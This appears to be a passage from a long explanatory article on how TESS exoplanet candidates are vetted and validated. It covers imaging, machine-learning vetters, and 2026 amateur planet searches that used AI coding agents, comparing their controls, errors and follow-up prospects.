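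Imaging matters more for small planets because many scenarios can explain a shallow dip about equally well, which makes the result depend heavily on the priors. A sharp image changes the priors by ruling out most of the possible companions. For the 49 planets that needed an image, almost all the probability it removed came from scenarios with a companion bound to the target star, mainly those in which the planet orbits the companion. So imaging mostly removes doubt about which star the planet orbits, and therefore how large it is.

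Without an image, all 49 would have become "possible planets" rather than likely false positives, so failing without one doesn't mean that a candidate is probably false. TOI-4307 b is 1.39 times as wide as Earth, almost the same width as Rabtsevich's candidate. Its false-positive probability was 4.8 percent without the image and about one in eight million with it.

Such a small number is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. Of the 133 candidates that met both thresholds, Collier and colleagues rejected 13 because Gaia data or a catalogue of companions suggested there was another star that the calculation had not properly included. They set aside eight more that narrowly failed when they recalculated the probabilities with slightly different transit times and periods. After further checks, and leaving out 23 planets that other teams were already studying, they published 80 validated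 planets, 64 of them new.

### Machine-learning systems for thousands of candidates

Specialised machine-learning systems can apply the same checks to far more signals than people could review. RAVEN, from the University of Warwick, comes closest to covering the whole process, from finding a dip to validating the planet. Its developers added simulated planets and eight kinds of simulated false positives to real TESS light curves. They trained two types of classifier on these simulations and on real examples of variable stars and instrument noise. RAVEN combines the classifiers' output with prior probabilities, including the probability that the dip comes from the target's position. It validates a candidate if the probability that it is a planet exceeds 99 percent when compared with each kind of false positive separately, and if it is less than eight times as wide as Earth.

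The search of 2.2 million stars covered orbital periods of 0.5 to 16 days. The team validated 118 planets, including the 31 new ones, and Universe Today reports 2,170 candidates in total. At the same rates, a search of 126,000 stars would yield about 125 candidates and seven validated planets, two of them newly detected. This comparison is rough because the two searches used different amounts of data per star, but it suggests that finding one plausible new candidate in a search the size of Rabtsevich's would be unsurprising.

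Rabtsevich's candidate might be too shallow for RAVEN. The first version of RAVEN accepts only dips deeper than 300 ppm, according to the summary in Cowing (2025). A planet 1.4 times as wide as Earth causes a dip that deep only if its star is less than about 0.74 times as wide as the Sun, and TIC 4206066 could be wider or narrower than that.

NASA's ExoMiner++ is a neural network that sorts signals other software has already found. It is modelled on how experts read a vetting report, with separate parts for the folded light curve, the odd and even dips, the images and other evidence. A final stage combines their results into a score from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as a planet candidate. In *ExoMiner++ on TESS with Transfer Learning from Kepler*, Valizadegan, Martinho and colleagues (2025) trained it on labelled signals from both TESS and Kepler, because the Kepler labels were more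 reliable.

The 7,000 candidates that Wright took for planets were detections of fewer than 2,000 separate objects. Valizadegan and colleagues ran the model on 147,568 unlabelled detections, and 7,330 scored as planet candidates. TESS software often detects the same object several times, in different sectors and combinations of sectors, so these 7,330 detections correspond to 1,987 objects. Of those, 1,868 were already official candidates, 69 were already on the list of candidates from outside the mission, and only 50 were new. NASA added to the confusion by announcing that the model had identified 7,000 "targets" as candidates.

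The first ExoMiner++ handles only the two-minute data. *ExoMiner++ 2.0* (Martinho, Valizadegan and colleagues, 2026) extends it to the full-frame images and adds a map of the positions and brightnesses of neighbouring stars. According to the paper, the earlier model lacked such a map and so could not detect a bright neighbour that might be causing the dip. The full-frame signals used in the paper come from Sectors 36 to 72. The reported observations of TIC 4206066 all fall outside that range, so its absence from the paper's catalogue would not be evidence against the candidate.

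The largest new list, with 10,091 new candidates, comes from Roth and colleagues, who searched 83.7 million light curves from TESS's first year. They used random forests, which combine the results of many simple decision trees, to sort signals into transits, eclipsing binaries and neither. Further automatic checks left about 50,000 signals, and at least one person looked at every signal that made the final list. The full list has 11,554 entries, including candidates that were already known and 411 with only one observed transit.

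Most of the 11,554 candidates are hot Jupiters, giant planets very close to their stars. Roth and colleagues had followed up only one new candidate, the giant planet with the 74-metre-per-second wobble. It was real, but they chose it partly because its light curve looked promising, and they did not measure the false-positive rate of the whole list. *10,091 New Exoplanet Candidates Found In Largest Single Discovery Yet* (Carpineti, 2026) quotes Joshua Roth as saying that follow-up is the next step. Roth and colleagues would probably have missed Rabtsevich's signal in the 2018 data, because their search required a signal-to-noise ratio above 10 and an ordinary sector gives only 5.7 in the 200 ppm example.

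### How many candidates survive

By 12 March 2026, astronomers had confirmed 760 of the nearly 8,000 TESS candidates, or about 10 percent, according to Roth and colleagues. Many of the others are still waiting for observations, so the percentage depends on the backlog as well as on how many candidates are real planets.

In the high-resolution imaging study, Collier and colleagues processed 584 official candidates that had already passed the mission's review. Of these, 133 (23 percent) met the thresholds for validation. Another 160 (27 percent) looked false, because their light curves resembled those of eclipsing binaries or the signal probably came from a neighbouring star. The other half remained undecided. Earlier follow-up had already removed many of the candidates that were easiest to confirm or rule out.

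Several teams have measured how well automated vetting works by testing it on signals whose causes were already known.

| Test | Signals that passed and were real | Real signals that passed | Main limit for TIC 4206066 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAVEN, score above 0.9 | 97% | 66% | needs dips deeper than 300 ppm |
| ExoMiner++, score above 0.5 | 93% | 95% | needs two-minute data |
| exoVetter, all signals above its minimum strength | 69% | 75% | counts eclipsing binaries as real |
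| exoVetter, strong signals with periods up to 12 days | 81% | 89% | most small planets are too weak |

The ExoMiner++ figures look excellent partly because many of the non-planets were easy to recognise. The model rejected 99.7 percent of catalogued eclipsing binaries, but only 90 percent of the official candidates that follow-up later exposed as false. The 90 percent figure is the relevant one for a signal that has already passed the obvious checks.

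exoVetter is the free vetting program that Matthew Dallas and colleagues tested on stars that Kepler had also observed. Their last row doesn't apply to this candidate. They define signal strength as the depth of the dip divided by the scatter of the light curve, and "strong" means a ratio above 7. With 100 ppm of noise over two hours, half-hour readings like those in the test would scatter by about 200 ppm. A dip of 230 to 460 ppm would then have a ratio of about 1.2 to 2.3, close to the minimum of 1.3. Even the 69 percent figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because Dallas and colleagues chose their thresholds and measured the results on the same signals.

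They also tested whether TESS images can show that a signal comes from the wrong star. Of 281 signals that Kepler had found to be clearly off-target, exoVetter caught 162, or 58 percent. Among the brighter stars, it caught 47 of 70. It wrongly flagged only one of 27 on-target signals. So if TIC 4206066 passed a similar check, the odds that the dip comes from another star would fall to about a third or two-fifths of their earlier value, but a background binary would remain a serious possibility.

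None of these tests gives a survival rate for small, short-period candidates around nearby stars. The sample Collier and colleagues used is probably the closest match, since 216 of its 603 candidates were smaller than 2.6 Earth widths and orbited bright stars, but Collier and colleagues don't report how many of those 216 survived. TIC 4206066 also hasn't passed the official review that all 603 had, so its chances before any follow-up are probably lower than theirs. A successful November prediction would narrow that difference.

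A second planet with an 11.13-day orbit would also help, if the evidence for it proved convincing. Collier and colleagues validated 33 percent of candidates around stars with more than one candidate, compared with 16 percent of those that were the only candidate around their star. That gap is partly because the stars with several candidates were brighter and TESS had observed them for longer.

### Cheap searches and scarce telescopes

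Kevin Hardegree-Ullman expects people to keep using AI tools for searches and basic vetting, but he told Wright that the tools "won't necessarily be helpful in the process of confirming planets". He said confirmation is hard because there are too many candidates, astronomers compete for a limited number of telescopes, and some stars are too faint for follow-up.

The low cost of searching supports his view. Dallas and colleagues searched and vetted all 324,530 of their light curves on rented computers in under 20 minutes, for less than seven dollars. They estimate that a typical laptop could have done it in about a week. Cheaper searches produce more candidates but don't increase the time available on large telescopes to confirm them.

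RAVEN is a partial counterexample, since it validated 118 planets with a calculation based on TESS data and priors. Collier and colleagues also validated six of them with TRICERATOPS. For three of the six, TRICERATOPS needed a sharp image to reach the conclusion that RAVEN reached without one. The comparison doesn't show how often RAVEN is wrong, because it includes only planets that both programs validated.

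Hardegree-Ullman is probably right about a planet as small as Rabtsevich's, though his point about faint stars applies less here because TIC 4206066 is bright. The star is also nearby, which makes it a good target for high-resolution imaging, and Collier and colleagues suggest giving small planets priority for such imaging. Measuring the star's wobble would take dozens of observations on one of the best spectrographs, so imaging is the more realistic next step.

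Rabtsevich would still have to persuade someone to take it. Astronomers coordinate much of this work through a follow-up programme for official TESS candidates, and his candidate isn't official. He could submit it to the list of candidates from outside the mission, which had 3,926 entries in January 2026. Roth and colleagues are adding 10,091 more.

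## Other planet searches by individuals using AI

Besides Rabtsevich's, at least four accounts describe people searching public NASA data for planets in 2026 with a general-purpose AI tool doing most of the programming. 日本時事新聞 reports that researchers had already used Google's machine learning in 2017 to find Kepler-90i, the eighth known planet around its star. They built a neural network and trained it on 15,000 signals that astronomers had classified. The people searching in 2026 instead typed instructions to tools not designed for astronomy.

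### Two searches that OpenAI published

OpenAI's *Searching for distant planets with Astra* (24 November 2026) describes two amateur astronomers who worked separately. Kevin Bond is an engineer at OpenAI, and Ethan Byrd founded Primitive, an email infrastructure startup.

Bond used Codex to search Kepler light curves of about 100,000 stars. One agent picked out promising signals and a second examined them more closely. Bond also had Codex revise the program repeatedly and tested whether the changes improved the search. The search flagged more than 200 signals, ten of which came from planets that astronomers had already confirmed.

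He then focused on two stars. KIC 5689121 is about half as wide as the Sun and dims every 13.8 days. A planet causing those dips would be about 2.4 times as wide as Earth and block roughly 1,900 ppm of the star's light, at least four times the fraction that the planet proposed for TIC 4206066 would block. KIC 6691030 is fainter and dims every 4.8 days. Its dips would fit a planet smaller than Neptune.

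Faisal notes that neither star is on Kepler's list of objects worth a closer look. A comment by Vishal Gajjar of the SETI Institute may explain why. He said Bond's work shows how citizen scientists can use AI to help explore the Kepler Bonus catalogue, which contains stars outside Kepler's original targets. Kepler recorded these stars because they happened to be near a target, and the mission's routine planet search skipped them. An overlooked planet is therefore more plausible around one of these stars than around one NASA's software had searched. But these stars often have a brighter neighbour, which could be the star that is actually dimming.

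Byrd tried several AI models before choosing Astra, an OpenAI model, to search data, mainly from TESS, on about 19 million stars. Astra reviewed published methods, wrote the software and made the first checks. Byrd designed one broad search and another for the habitable zone, the range of distances from a star where a planet with a suitable atmosphere could have liquid water. The first pass produced 49 candidates, which he announced on X on 24 October. He has sent one of the most promising to TESS researchers and is preparing two more.

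Byrd's list has one candidate per 390,000 stars, compared with about one per 1,000 in the RAVEN search. He may have filtered very strictly, or most of his stars may have been too faint to reveal a small planet. His threshold matters a lot because he searched about 150 times as many stars as Rabtsevich. If the earlier estimate for Gaussian noise also holds for his data, a 7.1-sigma threshold would produce about one false alarm and a 6-sigma threshold about 1,800. Byrd has promised a paper and his data, which should show which threshold he used.

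OpenAI has a commercial interest in both stories. It sells the tools, employs Bond, and released a new version of Astra to developers a week before the post. The title names Astra, but the only signals that an outsider reportedly recovered came from Bond's search with Codex. Bond also presumably knows Codex better than most hobbyists. However, the post describes the signals as unconfirmed and says that confirmation could take months or years. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's Codex, Astra Help Astronomers Spot Possible Exoplanets* (2026) also notes that none of the new candidates is confirmed.

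### Known planets as a test

Recovering known planets is a useful control because it tests the whole program on signals whose cause is already known. If the program misread the files, or erased the dips while removing slow variations in a star's brightness, it would probably miss even easy planets. Bond took the ten known planets he recovered as evidence that his program could detect the kind of signal he wanted.

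Finding ten known planets is hard to judge as a result without knowing how many were in the data. Astronomers have confirmed 2,787 planets that Kepler discovered, and the telescope observed roughly 200,000 stars during its main mission. A random 100,000 of those stars would have around 1,400 known planets, and finding only ten would be a very poor result. If Bond searched the Bonus catalogue, where astronomers know of far fewer planets, ten might be all there were. Finding ten out of ten would suggest, with 95 percent confidence, that the program finds at least 74 percent of similar planets. Finding ten out of 50 would suggest that it finds about 20 percent.

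This control doesn't measure false detections, since even a program that flagged every star would recover every known planet. The accounts include no explanation of what caused Bond's other 190 or so signals. If Bond kept the changes to his code that recovered more of those ten planets, he tuned the program to find them, and they are no longer an independent test.

### A repeat by someone else

Bond contacted an astronomer at the SETI Institute, who repeated the search and found the same two signals. Faisal says the astronomer was Gajjar, while 日本時事新聞 quotes Gajjar but doesn't say who did the search.

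Faisal describes a separate search by the astronomer, but 凤凰网's *业余天文爱好者借AI从海量恒星数据中筛出系外行星候选，仍需专业复核* (2026) could mean either a separate search or a rerun of Bond's program. A separate search would make a coding error unlikely, but a rerun would repeat any bug in the program.

Wright doesn't report that Rabtsevich's program recovered any known planets or that an outside astronomer found the same dips, and neither check is known to have been done. MIT approved Rabtsevich's observing request, but that didn't require repeating his analysis. He may have tested his program on known planets without telling the press.

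### A known planet reported as new

*Finding New Worlds* (January 2026) shows that testing a program on known planets doesn't prevent serious mistakes. Its author "vibe coded" the search program by describing it in conversation to GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool. The program found an orbital period of 0.8379 days for the planet Kepler-10b, very close to the true 0.8376, and the account reports similarly small errors for three other planets.

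The program next searched 16 stars, and the account identifies three of the resulting signals as those same three planets. The periods don't match:

| Planet named in the account | Period of the signal | Planet's actual period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L 98-59 d | 2.25 days | about 7.5 days |
| HD 23472 b | 0.98 days | about 17.7 days |
| TOI-700 c | 10.4 days | about 16 days |

The first signal fits a different planet of the same star, L 98-59 b, but the account presents all three signals as proof that the program was accurate.

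The search then moved to stars without known planets and found a 4.78-day signal at KIC 8554498. The account calls this "genuinely new", but the signal almost certainly comes from a known planet, KOI-5Ab. KIC 8554498 is also KOI-5, one of the first entries on Kepler's list of objects of interest. The encyclopedia article *KOI 5* gives both names and says that astronomers had suspected planets there since 2009. According to NASA, KOI-5Ab has an orbit of roughly five days and was detected by Kepler and later by TESS. Astronomers confirmed the planet in January 2021, after years of uncertainty about which of the system's three stars it orbited.

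The account's figures should have raised doubts. It gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 5,837 for 48 transits with a depth of 383 parts per million (ppm). That would require noise below 0.5 ppm over one transit, while Kepler's noise for a star like this is tens of ppm. The true ratio would be closer to 100. The depth also falls to about 300 ppm in one test and 40 ppm in another. The estimated width, about twice Earth's, assumes that the star is as wide as the Sun. NASA puts the planet's size near that of Jupiter or Saturn, at least four times as wide as the estimate.

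Kepler had found this strong signal years earlier, but *Finding New Worlds* asks why Kepler's software would miss it and suggests strict thresholds and limited attention. It concedes that the candidate might be a false positive, but it doesn't consider that the planet might already be known, and it includes no later correction. This is a good reason to look up TIC 4206066 under all its names.

### GJ 774, where an agent did almost everything

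The paper on GJ 774 is the best documented of these searches, and it discloses that AI did nearly all the work. Tripp, a software engineer with no training in astronomy, wanted to test whether an agent could find, check and write up a planet candidate with minimal human input. The agent, Hark, chose the sample, found the candidate, wrote the code, ran the tests and wrote the paper. Tripp gave it brief, non-technical instructions and has not independently checked the analyses.

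Hark started with 38,746 signals that NASA's software had detected but the main lists of planets and candidates didn't include. Automatic cuts reduced these to 379. Hark examined five candidates around red dwarfs and kept the strongest. The paper gives these numbers, so readers can account for this selection when judging the result, which they can't do for Rabtsevich's search.

TESS observed GJ 774 in eight sectors from 2019 to 2026, and data from the last four, from March to June 2026, were not used in the selection. None of 100,000 scrambled versions of the 2026 data had a dip as deep as the one at the predicted times, so the probability of such a match by chance is below about three in 100,000. Allowing for the five candidates that Hark examined raises this limit to 15 in 100,000, and allowing for all 379 raises it to 1.2 percent. The last figure rises to about 5 percent when Hark's own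 measurements of the star's brightness are used instead of MIT's.

The paper gives a false-positive probability of 0.26, far above the 0.015 limit for validation. Most of this comes from the chance that the planet orbits GJ 774 B, the fainter star of the pair, instead of GJ 774 A. Eclipsing binaries account for only about 0.005, so if the dip is real, the calculation gives a 99.5 percent chance that a planet orbits one of the two stars.

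If the planet orbited B, B's light would have to drop by 1,089 ppm. Hark measured a drop of 109 ± 115 ppm, which favours A, but the 2026 data fit A poorly. In the main versions of the analysis, the probability that A is the host ranges from 0.59 to 0.97, depending on the data and assumptions. All of these versions assume that the dip comes from one of the two stars. The paper proposes a fairly cheap test, which is to observe a few transits with a one-metre telescope on the ground. Such a telescope can separate the stars, so the observations should show whether B is dimming.

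Hark also noticed a mistake in the professional records. The only sharp image listed under GJ 774 A was actually of GJ 774 B. Catching this suggests careful work, though the rest of the analysis could still be wrong. The paper acknowledges that the original calculations and the checks could share an error, because Hark wrote the calculations and many of the programs that checked them. NASA's software gives the analysis better support, since it had measured nearly the same period, depth and duration.

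### How the searches compare

| Search | Data | Stars searched | AI tools | Controls | Outside check | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rabtsevich | TESS | over 126,000 | Claude Code, Codex, Jev | hidden data; times published in advance | none reported | candidate |
| Bond | Kepler | about 100,000 | Codex | ten known planets recovered | astronomer found two signals again | two main candidates |
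| Byrd | mainly TESS | about 19 million | Astra | first checks by Astra | one candidate awaiting analysis | 49 candidates |
| Tripp | TESS | 38,746 existing signals | Hark | new data, scrambled data and artificial transits | NASA's software had found the signal | candidate, host star uncertain |
| *Finding New Worlds* | Kepler and TESS | 16 at first, later total unclear | GitHub Copilot | known planets | none reported | almost certainly a known planet |

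Rabtsevich's advance prediction is a stronger test of his signal than anything reported for Bond's or Byrd's. New data also supported a prediction in Tripp's paper, but Hark made it after TESS had collected that data, so readers have to trust that the 2026 measurements did not influence the choices behind it. The paper reports a few small influences of this kind, such as the use of a transit shape fitted partly to the 2026 data.

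### The searches nobody hears about

These reports can't show how often AI-assisted searches succeed, because people who find nothing rarely write about it. Suppose 300 people tried this and each had a 3 percent chance of finding a convincing false candidate. About nine would find one, and they would be the most likely to post their results, so readers would see about nine promising discoveries without learning of the other searches.

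Companies also select which stories to publish. OpenAI can choose its examples from a huge number of users and has little reason to write about a hobbyist whose agent spent a month on signals that turned out to be noise. Two success stories are therefore compatible with a high or a very low success rate.

The reports also don't show how much difference the AI made. Bond and Byrd used search methods that astronomers had already published, and neither is reported to have run an older program on the same stars for comparison. The AI tools plausibly saved a lot of programming time, but the reports don't show that the tools found signals a standard program would have missed.

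A fair test would require people to register their searches in advance and report every result. Wanderers comes closer than most by publishing the number of signals it rejects. Rabtsevich has promised to report a failed prediction, which also helps, but this covers only the last stage of his project and doesn't show how many other people searched the same data and gave up.

### Who checks the candidates

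Rabtsevich would probably have to publish a peer-reviewed paper before he could add his candidate to the list for discoveries from outside the mission. According to Tripp's paper, ExoFOP, the website that astronomers use to coordinate follow-up, has required this for community candidates since 19 August 2026, and Rabtsevich did his search in September. He could still contact astronomers directly, as Bond and Byrd did.

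The rule keeps weak candidates off the list, but it passes much of the checking to journal referees. Tripp's paper has dozens of tests and six appendices, which took only a few instructions from Tripp to produce but might take a referee days to check properly. If the referee finds a mistake, Hark can quickly produce a revised version, which someone also has to check.

Journals and preprint sites are responding with rules about disclosure and responsibility. The American Astronomical Society (AAS) will require a statement on AI use with new submissions to its journals starting in autumn 2026. The statement covers text, code and figures prepared for a manuscript, but not the general use of AI in research, which might include choosing which star to study.

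In May 2026, arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit obviously AI-generated work, 404 Media reported. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, wrote that authors are responsible for errors their AI tools introduce. Tripp accepts responsibility for submitting the GJ 774 paper and for the accuracy of the AI disclosure, but says that verifying every technical detail would take expertise Tripp lacks. Honest disclosure helps referees decide what to check, but they still have just as much to check.

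Individuals have added few candidates so far. Byrd's 49 are about half a percent of the 10,091 that Roth and colleagues found. The archive listed 383 planets discovered in 2026 by 26 November, so even if only a tenth of those 10,091 were real, confirming them at that pace would take more than two years. But a few hundred amateur reports could take astronomers more time than their number suggests, because each amateur may use a different program and different checks, while a professional survey tests thousands of signals with one documented method.

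Amateurs can do some of this work themselves. NASA offers ExoMiner++ as a free download, and an agent could run it and other standard vetting programs before its user contacts anyone. Byrd has submitted only one of his 49 candidates so far, which keeps the TESS researchers' workload manageable. Amateurs can also propose a specific observation that could disprove the candidate, as Tripp's paper does, so that an astronomer can judge whether the test is worth a few hours of telescope time.
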